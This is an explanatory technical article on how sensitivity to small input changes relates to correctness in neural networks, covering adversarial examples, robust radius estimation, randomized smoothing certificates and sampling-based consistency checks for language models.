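# Stable errors and fragile correct answers in neural networks: what sensitivity to small input changes shows about correctness

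## Stability, correctness and the four cases

A neural network's answer is stable if it stays the same when someone changes the input slightly or asks the same question again, and correct if it agrees with the facts. Engineers use stability as evidence of correctness because stability is easy to measure and correctness often is not. Since 2013, researchers in adversarial robustness have studied how easily tiny input changes can flip a network's answer, and many methods for catching errors now treat this sensitivity as a warning. The warning misses wrong answers that stay the same under every small change, and it wrongly flags correct answers that flip.

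### What the models output

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes. The classifier receives the picture as a list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels, and computes a score for each class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is commonly used as a measure of confidence.

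The network's answer changes where two classes tie for the top score, and the inputs where this happens form the decision boundary. With only two classes, a single score $f(x)$ is enough. A positive score means one class, a negative score means the other, and the boundary is where $f(x)=0$. Every possible picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The boundary divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and each picture lies at some distance from the nearest edge of its region.

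Stability for a language model can mean agreement among answers randomly sampled for exactly the same question. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Always taking the most likely token produces the greedy answer, which is the same each time. Tokens can also be drawn at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can yield different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's greedy answer with 15 random samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5, and counted two answers as the same if each logically implied the other.

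A perturbation is a change to an input that is meant to leave the right answer unchanged. For images, the usual perturbation shifts each pixel value by no more than some small amount, written $\epsilon$. Mirroring a photograph or zooming in slightly also counts, and *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) relies on changes of this kind. For text, the change may be a single word. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the example of deleting the word "just" from a spam email, which is still spam but may now get past the filter. Some small changes do alter the right answer, even when they are meant not to. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call the result an invariance-based adversarial example when the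 true label changes but the model's answer does not.

An answer is stable relative to a stated set of perturbations or repeated samples if it stays the same across the whole set. It is fragile relative to that set if it changes for at least one member, or for more than a stated share of them.

### How sensitivity came to be read as a warning

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that changes too small to see can make an accurate image classifier give the wrong label. They had expected a network that recognises objects well to ignore such changes, because they cannot turn one kind of object into another. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network output a label they had chosen. The search succeeded on every network they studied and for every image they tried. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier,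 had labelled a set of photographs correctly, but after the changes it labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They called the altered images adversarial examples, meaning inputs altered slightly and on purpose so that the model answers wrongly.

A network's correct answers can be stable under random noise but fragile under deliberately chosen changes of similar size. In one experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small network made no errors on its training digits after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added. It got all of them wrong after deliberately chosen distortions that averaged only 0.058.

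In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple arithmetic explanation of how small input changes can alter a classifier's answer. A linear classifier computes its score by multiplying each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adding the results. If every pixel shifts by $\epsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. Each pixel changes by only $\epsilon$, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the score moves by 10.5, which can easily be enough to change the answer. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly over short distances. Their attack, the fast gradient sign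 method, calculates how the network's training loss responds to each pixel, then shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. Their best-known example applies a shift of 0.007 to a photograph classified by GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The photograph looks the same afterwards, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts that the label changes from "panda" to "gibbon".

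Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that classifiers with good test results had not learned the concepts that make a label right. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they perform well only on the kinds of input they are expected to meet. The errors could not be detected from low confidence either. With a larger shift of 0.25, a simple classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered MNIST digits and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 79.3%.

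This was a judgement on classifiers as a whole, and it does not carry over directly to a single answer. GoogLeNet labelled the original panda correctly. The other photographs that made adversarial examples famous were also classified correctly before they were altered, so they are evidence that correct answers can be fragile. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin report in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that experiments suggest this weakness exists in all convolutional networks, a standard design for image classifiers, and for almost any image. Theoretical work on why this happens continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). If almost every image has an adversarial example close by, finding one is weak evidence about whether the original answer was right.

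The size of the input change needed to alter an answer may be more informative about correctness than whether any change can alter it, and so may how often ordinary changes do. In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) showed two images that a classifier labelled with equal confidence, one correctly and one wrongly. Under natural transformations, the classifier's probabilities fluctuated for the misclassified image but held fairly steady for the other. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) found that the median robust radius, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, was about five times as large for correct answers as for wrong ones in one ordinary network. Many error detectors for language models rest on a similar idea. As Tan and colleagues point out, they assume that answers which agree across samples are more likely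 to be right.

### The four cases

An answer is either right or wrong, and either stable or fragile under a stated set of changes, which gives four cases. In the table below, the changes for images are all changes to the pixel values up to a fixed small size. For questions, 15 random samples are compared with the greedy answer. All the examples except the panda are invented.

| Case | Image classifier | Language model |
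|---|---|---|
| Stable correct answer | A clear photograph of a school bus gets the label "school bus", and no allowed shift alters it. | "What is the capital of France?" All 15 samples give Paris. |
| Fragile correct answer | A panda gets the label "panda", which becomes "gibbon" after a shift of 0.007. | "When did the Peace of Westphalia end the Thirty Years' War?" The greedy answer is 1648, but four samples give other years. |
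| Fragile error | A wolf in snow gets the label "husky", and a slight shift turns it into "wolf". | "Who composed *Fidelio*?" The greedy answer is Mozart, but six samples give Beethoven, who did. |
| Stable error | The back of a dog gets the label "cat", and no allowed shift alters it. | "What is the capital of Australia?" All 15 samples give Sydney. (It is Canberra.) |

A detector that uses only stability gets two of the four cases right, accepting the stable correct answer and flagging the fragile error. It wrongly flags the panda, which is a fragile correct answer, and misses the dog, which is a stable error.

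Stable errors are not rare. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a method that feeds a classifier many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label, or abstains if the vote is too close. With 100 noisy copies per image on ImageNet, it returned the right label for 65% of the images, abstained on 12%, and returned a wrong label for the other 23%. Each of those wrong labels also won a vote over 100,000 copies. "Stable" is used more loosely here than in the table, since a label can win clearly without winning every vote. Most of the abstentions fell on images that the larger vote got wrong, so a close vote did point to error, but about a quarter of the labels the method returned were still wrong.

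### What the model can supply and what it cannot

Anyone with access to a model can test whether an answer is stable by comparing the model's outputs on slightly changed inputs, without knowing the correct answer. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split a classifier's error under perturbation into an accuracy part and a stability part. The stability part doesn't involve labels, so they could reduce it by training on unlabelled images.

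Whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the model. Suppose a language model correctly names the holder of a public office, and the office then changes hands. The model's samples agree as much as before, but the answer is now wrong. The same problem arises with images. Zhang and Sun print a photograph that looks like a cat but could equally be the back of a dog. The pixels do not show which it is; someone would have to know how the picture came about. A classifier could label it "cat" with perfect stability in either case, so stability alone cannot establish correctness.

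### Two meanings of "robust"

Papers on adversarial examples often report how robust a model is, but whether a stable error counts for or against the model depends on how robustness is defined. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions by what each compares the model's answer on the changed input with. Here $h$ is the model, $c$ is the truth, $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is the changed one.

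Under the prediction-change definition, an attack succeeds when it changes the model's answer, so that $h(x') \neq h(x)$. This does not depend on whether either answer is correct, so a stable error counts as robust. The robust radius also measures prediction change, so it can be just as large for an error as for a correct answer.

Under the error-region definition, an attack succeeds when $h(x') \neq c(x')$, that is, when the model is wrong about the changed input. If the model is already wrong about the original input, no change is needed for the attack to succeed, so a stable error counts as a failure at distance zero.

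The prediction-change and error-region definitions can give very different measures of robustness for the same model. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules over on-off switches that answer "yes" only if certain switches are all on. Suppose the true rule requires three switches, and the model has learned a rule that requires those three and 17 others. If the three are on and the 17 are off, the right answer is "yes" but the model outputs "no". That output changes only if all 17 switches are flipped, so it withstands 16 flips under the prediction-change definition, but under the error-region definition it has already failed. By the paper's formulas, the model's robustness averaged over all inputs is about ten flips under prediction change and at most four under error region.

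The definitions agree if the model is right about every original input and the true answer stays the same throughout each input's neighbourhood. Diochnos and colleagues note that both assumptions are reasonable in some settings, for example when an attacker starts from correctly labelled photographs and makes changes that people cannot see. But someone who wants to know whether an answer is right cannot assume that the model is right about the original input.

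A third widely used definition, which Diochnos and colleagues call corrupted instance, requires the model's answer on the perturbed input to differ from the correct answer for the original input, $h(x') \neq c(x)$. It agrees with the error-region definition as long as the perturbation doesn't change the correct answer.

### Splitting the error on 100 images

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use the corrupted-instance definition and divide the resulting error in two:

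$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is the share of inputs for which the model is wrong somewhere within distance $\epsilon$, including on the original input. The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the ordinary error rate on the original inputs. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. The robust error is the sum of the other two, because a model that is wrong somewhere within $\epsilon$ is either wrong on the original input or right on it and wrong only after a change.

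Suppose a classifier labels 100 images, and tests with a fixed $\epsilon$ sort its answers as follows.

| Case | Images | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable correct answer | 70 | – | – | – | – |
| Fragile correct answer | 12 | – | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Fragile error | 10 | 10 | – | 10 | 10 |
| Stable error | 8 | 8 | – | 8 | – |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 12 | 30 | 22 |

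Boundary error counts only fragile correct answers, while natural error counts stable and fragile wrong answers together. Suppose further training makes the ten fragile errors stable and changes nothing else. The robust error remains at 30, but the prediction-change count falls from 22 to 12. The classifier has improved by the prediction-change measure, yet it is still wrong about the same 18 images, and checking for instability would no longer reveal any of those mistakes.

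Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57% for their training method, TRADES, against attackers with full access to the network. This figure estimates the share of stable correct answers, but it may be too high because an attack can miss a perturbation that changes the answer. Only a certificate, a proof that no perturbation below a given size changes the answer, rules this out. The other 43% is a mix of fragile correct answers, stable errors and fragile errors, in proportions that can't be worked out from this score alone.

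A toy problem in the same paper gives an extreme example of how stability and correctness can diverge. The inputs are points on a line, divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that always answers "positive" has zero boundary error because its answer never changes, but it is wrong half the time. One that follows the stripes exactly is never wrong, but a change of size $\epsilon$ can always move a point into a neighbouring stripe, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%.

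A fair objection to this example is that a point that moves into the next stripe gets a new true label, so the perfect classifier is right to change its answer. Under the error-region definition, it has no failures. Its poor score comes from testing changes large enough to alter the true label, and any stability test can have this problem if its perturbations are badly chosen.

### Measuring how well instability ranks errors

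Radius and sample agreement are matters of degree, so a detector usually produces a score, and someone then chooses a threshold for flagging answers as suspect. To compare detectors without fixing that threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every error ranks above every correct answer, and guessing would give 0.5.

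Suppose a language model gives five greedy answers, each with a suspicion score equal to the number of samples, out of 15, that disagree with it. Two answers are wrong, with scores of 9 and 0, and three are right, with scores of 4, 1 and 0. That makes six pairs of one error and one correct answer. The error that scores 9 ranks above all three correct answers, which gives three points. The error that scores 0 is a stable error. It ranks below the correct answers that score 4 and 1 and ties with the one that scores 0, which adds half a point. The AUROC is 3.5 out of 6, or about 0.58.

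The average combines an AUROC of 1 for the fragile error with an AUROC of about 0.17 (half a point out of three) for the stable error, which is much worse than guessing. A stable error has the lowest possible suspicion score, so it can tie with a correct answer but never outrank one. An AUROC for instability therefore depends heavily on how many of the errors in the test are stable.

Yan and Weng obtained an AUROC of about 0.83 when they ranked an ordinary image classifier's answers by robust radius. This means that if one wrong answer and one right answer are picked at random, the wrong one lies closer to the decision boundary about five times out of six. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so 0.83 is not the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Suppose 25 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a threshold catches 20 of them but also flags a fifth of the correct answers, which is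 possible at this AUROC. The threshold then flags 215 answers, of which 195 are right.

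## Measuring the stability of an image classifier's answer

The robust radii that Yan and Weng ranked were estimates. Nobody has a practical way to compute the exact radius for a large neural network, so researchers measure stability in less exact ways. Adding random noise estimates how often an answer changes. Searching for a change that alters the answer gives an upper bound on the radius, and a certificate gives a lower bound. The procedure used to produce a stability score determines whether the answer could be more fragile than the score suggests.

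The score also depends on how the procedure measures the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ change of 1 can move one value across its whole range or move 1,000 values by about 0.03 each. Radii in different norms are not directly comparable, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the choice of norm as part of any claim about robustness.

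### Random noise

The easiest test is to add random noise to many copies of a picture and count how often the answer changes. If 2,000 noisy copies produce no change, one can be 95% confident that this kind of noise alters the answer less than about 0.15% of the time. A much smaller change could still alter the answer.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured how much a test that uses random changes can miss. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and trained a separate network to tell each of the 45 pairs of classes apart. A simple attack changed between 70% and 99.8% of the correct test answers, depending on the pair. For each image on which the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random changes of about the same $\ell_2$ length as the attack. For every pair,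 the network's answer changed under at least one of the 2,000 for at most 0.26% of these images. With random changes five times as long as the attack, the figure was still typically below 5%.

A random change of length $\delta$ in a space with $n$ dimensions is spread across all of them, so it typically moves the picture by only about $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ in any one direction. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55. If the decision boundary is flat, a typical random change therefore has to be about 55 times as long as the shortest attack to reach it. The most effective of 2,000 random changes might reach it at about 16 times the length of the shortest attack. For a few images in the experiment, much shorter random changes altered the classifier's answer, so either the real boundaries are not quite flat or the attack missed a shorter change that would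 have worked.

Sutton and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple model. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, the centres are $2\epsilon$ apart, and the classifier cuts the space in half midway between them. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the balls look as if they overlap almost completely. In high dimensions, however, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the slice through its centre, so nearly every point sits about $\epsilon$ from the boundary, on the correct side. The classifier is then very accurate, yet a push slightly longer than $\epsilon$ in the right direction changes almost any answer. For points spread evenly through the balls, the probability that a random change of length up to $\delta$ leads to an error is at most

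$$\left(1-\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1+\delta}\right)^2\right)^{n/2}.$$

With 196,608 pixel values, as in a 256-by-256 colour image, a change of length 0.1 in a well-chosen direction alters the classifier's answer for virtually every point. But random changes of length up to 2.5 cause an error at most about twice in a billion tries.

This result depends on a small gap between the data and the boundary. In a related model where the two classes touch, random changes caused errors at a noticeable rate in every dimension tested. The gap protects an answer from the very smallest changes, but it also makes the answer's weakness hard to detect by random testing. Sutton and colleagues call such an answer probabilistically stable but deterministically unstable, meaning that a random change will almost never alter it, but some small change will. Training on noisy images did little to remove the weakness,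 and heavy noise considerably reduced the networks' accuracy.

### Searching for a change that flips the answer

An attack uses the network's gradients to look for a harmful direction in which to change the input. If $\hat y(x)$ is the model's answer for input $x$, the task is to find the smallest change $\delta$ for which $\hat y(x+\delta)\neq\hat y(x)$. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) states the task with the true label in place of $\hat y(x)$, as is common in work on security. This version requires the true label, so anyone judging an answer of unknown correctness has to compare the model's answers before and after the change, as Yan and Weng do.

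No exact formula gives the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's answer, so attacks search for it step by step. The robust radius is no larger than any change that alters the answer, but an attack may miss a smaller change that also does.

Yan and Weng's RR-BS method tests changes along a single direction. It uses the fast gradient sign method, with the predicted label in place of the true one, to shift every pixel value by the same amount $r$. It doubles $r$ until the answer changes, then finds the crossing point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If the answer holds at 0.001 and changes at 0.002, the next test is at 0.0015. The search takes one backward pass through the network to get the gradient and 25 forward passes to compute answers. This locates the crossing very precisely, so most of the remaining error comes from the choice of direction, since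 a smaller shift in another direction might also change the answer.

RR-Fast, their second method, replaces the repeated tests with a straight-line estimate. It computes the logits, which are the raw class scores before softmax, at the original picture and again after a shift of 0.01. The difference gives a slope for each class. A rival class $i$ overtakes the predicted class at the distance

$$t_i=\frac{\text{predicted logit}-\text{logit}_i}{\text{slope}_i-\text{predicted slope}},$$

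and the smallest such distance is the estimated radius. A rival that never catches up gets a distance of infinity. Here is an invented example with three classes:

| Class | Logit | Slope | Distance at which it overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (predicted) | 5 | −400 | – |
| B | 3 | 600 | (5 − 3) / (600 + 400) = 0.002 |
| C | 4 | −150 | (5 − 4) / (−150 + 400) = 0.004 |

Class C is the runner-up on the original picture, but B rises so steeply that it overtakes A at half the distance C would need. The estimated radius is therefore 0.002. The denominator in Yan and Weng's printed formula has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake. With the numbers above, that sign would make both ratios negative, and the paper's rule for negative ratios would then make the radius infinite.

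RR-Fast doesn't check that the answer changes at the distance it reports, so that distance is not a guaranteed upper bound. The shift of 0.01 is also more than ten times the median radius of a correct answer in an ordinary network that Yan and Weng measured, which was about 0.0009. If the logits curve over that shift, the estimate can be too large or too small. One more forward pass, just beyond the estimated crossing, can test the estimate. If the answer has changed there, that distance is a true upper bound. Otherwise, the estimate is probably too small.

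This approach is faster. Yan and Weng timed several methods on CIFAR-10 with two graphics processors. FAB and DeepFool are older attacks that refine the direction during the search. The first row is the ordinary confidence score, which needs no search.

| Method | Images per second |
|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 952.4 |
| RR-Fast | 824.7 |
| RR-BS | 59.6 |
| FAB | 17.7 |
| DeepFool | 6.0 |

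The cheaper estimates cost little accuracy when the only aim was to rank answers by how suspect they were.

A weak attack makes an answer look more stable than it is, because it can miss a smaller change that a stronger attack would find. This has happened often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* points to a series of defences that looked robust until better attacks broke them. Every confirmed change gives an upper bound on the radius, so several attacks can be run and the smallest result kept. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) used FAB to estimate what share of answers were correct and had a radius above 8/255, then compared this with the robust accuracy from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points across the paper's CIFAR-10 models. This close agreement is reassuring,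 although both attacks could still miss the same change.

### Certificates

Exact certification methods can determine whether any change below a given size alters the answer, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reported in 2019 that these methods had not scaled past networks with about 100,000 activations (internal values). Conservative methods handle larger networks but may fail to certify an answer that is stable.

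Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of a picture, is a conservative method that works with a classifier of any size or design. If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier $g$ outputs the winner of that vote when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the top class has probability $p_A$ under this noise and the runner-up has probability $p_B$. The answer of $g$ then stays the same under every change with an $\ell_2$ length below

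$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, because 99% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 2.33. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the radius is $0.25\times(2.33+2.33)$, or about 1.16.

Changing the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the proof assumes only that $f$ assigns 99% of the original cloud to class A. In the worst case, the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the change, with everything beyond it in the other class. Even then, A's share of the cloud shrinks gradually. It is about 91% after a change of length 0.5 and 63% after a change of length 1, and it reaches 50% only at 1.16. Any other classifier that fits the known facts keeps at least as large a share for A. No formula can give a better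 guarantee from these two probabilities alone, because $f$ might have that flat boundary.

The calculation doesn't use the true label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the bound depends only on the class probability, which is why the method works for any classifier. A wrong label with 99% of the votes therefore gets the same radius, 1.16, as a correct one.

Noise can prove stability here, even though random testing missed nearby adversarial examples, because the certificate applies to the vote $g$ and not to the answer that $f$ gives for the clean picture. A small, well-aimed change may flip $f$'s answer on that picture, but it cannot change $f$'s answers on enough noisy copies to alter the majority. The certificate therefore guarantees nothing to a user who relies on $f$ instead of $g$.

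Switching to $g$ can also change the answer. More noise allows larger certificates but destroys image detail. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* were right 67% of the time with $\sigma=0.25$, 57% with $\sigma=0.5$ and 44% with $\sigma=1$, even though the underlying networks had been trained on noisy images.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the standard procedure estimates it by sampling. It uses 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a value that $p_A$ very probably exceeds. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. In the 2019 experiments, this took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that rate, a single processor would need about 1,500 hours for 50,000 ImageNet images. Researchers are still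 trying to reduce this time. *RRISE* (2026) estimates the radius with a surrogate model, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents another method intended to reduce the sampling.

A certificate can be much smaller than the true radius. One cause is a shortcut in the standard procedure, which assumes the worst case, $p_B=1-p_A$, instead of estimating the runner-up's probability. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) points out that this can only shrink the certified radius. For example, with $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.6$ and $p_B=0.1$, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the shortcut gives 0.13.

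The number of samples also limits the radius that the procedure can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 when $\sigma$ is 0.5. A classifier that always outputs "cat" has an infinite radius, but its certified radius would be only 1.9 at that $\sigma$. A large group of images with exactly the same maximum radius is a sign of this limit. More samples raise the limit, but only slowly.

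The guarantee is also limited to additive changes to the pixel values, as *Position* (2025) stresses. Rotating a photograph slightly can change its pixel values by far more than the certified radius, so the certificate does not cover such a rotation.

Rounding error can make a certificate false, because the proof assumes exact numbers and computers store only a limited number of digits. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that takes a single number, subtracts 210/255 and adds it back. It outputs 1 if the result exactly equals the original number, and 0 otherwise. With perfect arithmetic it would always output 1. On a computer, it output 1 for practically all of 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255, which gave a certified radius of 1.26. For noisy copies of 0, it output 1 only 46% of the time, so the smoothed answer there was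 0. The two points are about 0.82 apart, which is within the certified radius, so the certificate was false.

Voráček and Hein extended the trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two groups of classes. Their classifier was nominally certified as correct within a radius of 3 around every image, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. An attack on the smoothed classifier can expose such a fault, which is not visible from the certified radius alone, by succeeding inside that radius. The certified radius is supposed to be a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a successful attack gives an upper bound, which cannot be smaller.

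Voráček and Hein also devised a corrected procedure that takes almost no extra time for ordinary digital images. On the normal classifiers they tested, it produced certificates very similar to the uncorrected ones. Rounding therefore seems more dangerous when someone has a motive to cheat a test than in everyday use, though they caution that finding no false certificates in ordinary models does not prove there are none.

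### The logit margin as a cheap substitute

The logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, takes almost no extra computation because the classifier already computes all the logits. In the three-class example, it is 5 − 4 = 1. It does not bound the robust radius, because multiplying every logit by ten would make the margin ten times as large without moving the decision boundary. The margin can also involve the wrong class. In the example, C has the second-highest logit, but B's logit is the first to exceed A's as the input changes.

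The logit margin may rank a model's answers correctly by robust radius. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if answers with larger logit margins always have larger robust radii, and vice versa. They prove that the margin can replace the radius exactly when a model is margin-consistent. For any chosen radius, some cut-off on the margin then separates the stable answers from the fragile ones perfectly.

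Real models meet the condition only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of image pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.75 means that the measures agree on about seven pairs in eight. The researchers tested 32 models for CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, all trained on adversarial examples. For 30 of them, $\tau$ was between 0.68 and 0.85. A cut-off that caught 95% of the answers fragile at 8/255 wrongly flagged between 12% and 33% of the stable ones.

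In the other two models, $\tau$ was 0.28 and 0.43, and the same cut-off flagged about 83% of the stable answers. High overall robustness does not rule out this failure, since one of the two was among the most robust models tested. Both were trained with methods designed to increase the distance to the boundary, which may have weakened the usual link between distance and logits, but two models are too few to tell. The reliable way to check a model is to run an attack on a sample of images and compute $\tau$. Ngnawé and colleagues partly repaired both models by training a small extra network to predict the radius from internal activations, which raised $\tau$ to 0.57 and 0.62.

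It is less clear how well the substitute works for ordinary networks. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that distances to the boundary may mean little in a network where every answer is fragile, but Yan and Weng's results suggest otherwise. In their ordinary network, the median radius was about 0.0009 for correct answers and 0.00017 for wrong ones. Both are far below 8/255 (about 0.03), so nearly every answer would count as fragile at that threshold, but the relative sizes of the radii were still informative about correctness.

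### Natural variation and the average case

The robust radius describes the worst possible change, but outside an attack, most changes are accidental. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) instead estimate how likely an accidental change is to alter a particular answer. They give each input its own distribution of plausible changes, such as the known error of a sensor, sample from it, and count how often the answer flips.

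Two answers with the same radius can have different flip rates. Suppose a classifier uses a single measurement with normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, and the nearest boundary is 1 away. The answer flips about 16% of the time if that is the only boundary, and about 32% of the time if there is another at the same distance on the other side. With two measurements, the direction of the error also matters, because an error parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it.

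Scher and Trügler also found that distance to the boundary and flip rate ranked inputs somewhat differently in trained classifiers. They tested one model on measurements of iris flowers and another on radar readings of the ionosphere, with 10,000 random changes for each input. How closely the two rankings agreed depended on how large they assumed the input errors to be. Many inputs had flip rates close to zero despite large differences in distance, because once an input is too far from the boundary for the noise to change the answer, extra distance makes no practical difference.

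Random sampling can estimate a classifier's flip rate, the share of small input changes that alter its answer, even for inputs with many dimensions, such as photographs. If the true rate is 5%, then 10,000 samples will usually measure it to within half a percentage point, however many pixels the picture has. Randomized smoothing depends on the same fact. Sampling can't be relied on to find the worst change, because no feasible number of samples could explore all the possible changes. For photographs, the greater difficulty is deciding which changes to sample. Independent noise in each pixel is easy to generate, but it looks nothing like a change of lighting or camera angle, and an answer that stays the same under the noise may not stay the same under either of those.

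## Measuring the stability of a language model's answer

A small change is harder to define for text than for photographs, where the difficulty is deciding which small changes to test. A pixel value can change by 0.001, but a word cannot change slightly, and a very short edit can change the right answer. For example, deleting the word "to" from "A price falls to $20 from $80. What is the new price?" changes the answer from $20 to $60. But "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" look quite different and have the same answer. The number of edited letters or words is therefore a poor guide to whether the right answer has changed, and text has no equivalent of the $\epsilon$ used for images.

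Researchers use four kinds of test instead. The last one in the table changes embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent pieces of text.

| Test | Held fixed | Varied | Access needed | What a stable result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The whole prompt | The random draws of tokens | Text output only | The model seldom gives another answer to this exact prompt at these settings |
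| Surface edits and paraphrase | The intended question and the decoding method | Spelling, spacing or wording | Text output only | The answer does not depend on which of the tested versions someone types |
| Added context | The wording of the question | The text around it | Text output only | The answer survives that surrounding text |
| Noise on embeddings | The text of the prompt and the response | The numbers that represent each token | The model's internals | Each token of the response stays about as probable as before |

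### Repeated sampling leaves the input alone

Repeated sampling keeps the input fixed, so agreement among the samples shows only that the model gives one answer a high probability for that wording. A different wording can shift the probabilities, so an answer that is stable under sampling can still change when the question is paraphrased.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, compared the effect of rewording a question with the effect of sampling the answer again. They gave four models about 400 questions, each in seven equivalent wordings, and drew five samples per wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the disagreement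 rate was 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between repeated answers to one wording. In the one exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right. The comparison recorded only whether each answer was correct, so two different wrong answers counted as agreement.

Even greedy decoding, which should give the same answer every time, varies a little in practice. When Faghih and colleagues repeated greedy runs of one wording, correctness changed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases because the systems that ran the models were not fully deterministic. Rerunning the original wording therefore helps check whether a rewording caused a change in the answer.

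A small sample can also miss a lot of variation. If ten samples all agree, one can be 95% confident only that the model gives a different answer less than about 26% of the time.

### Semantic entropy

Sampled answers often differ in wording but not in meaning, so counting exact matches would make many stable answers look fragile. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

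1. Sample several answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten and change only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by mutual entailment. Two answers belong together if each logically implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgement. It compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group, and the answer starts a new group if none matches.
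3. Compute the entropy of the groups. If group $c$ has a share $p_c$ of the total probability, the semantic entropy is

$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

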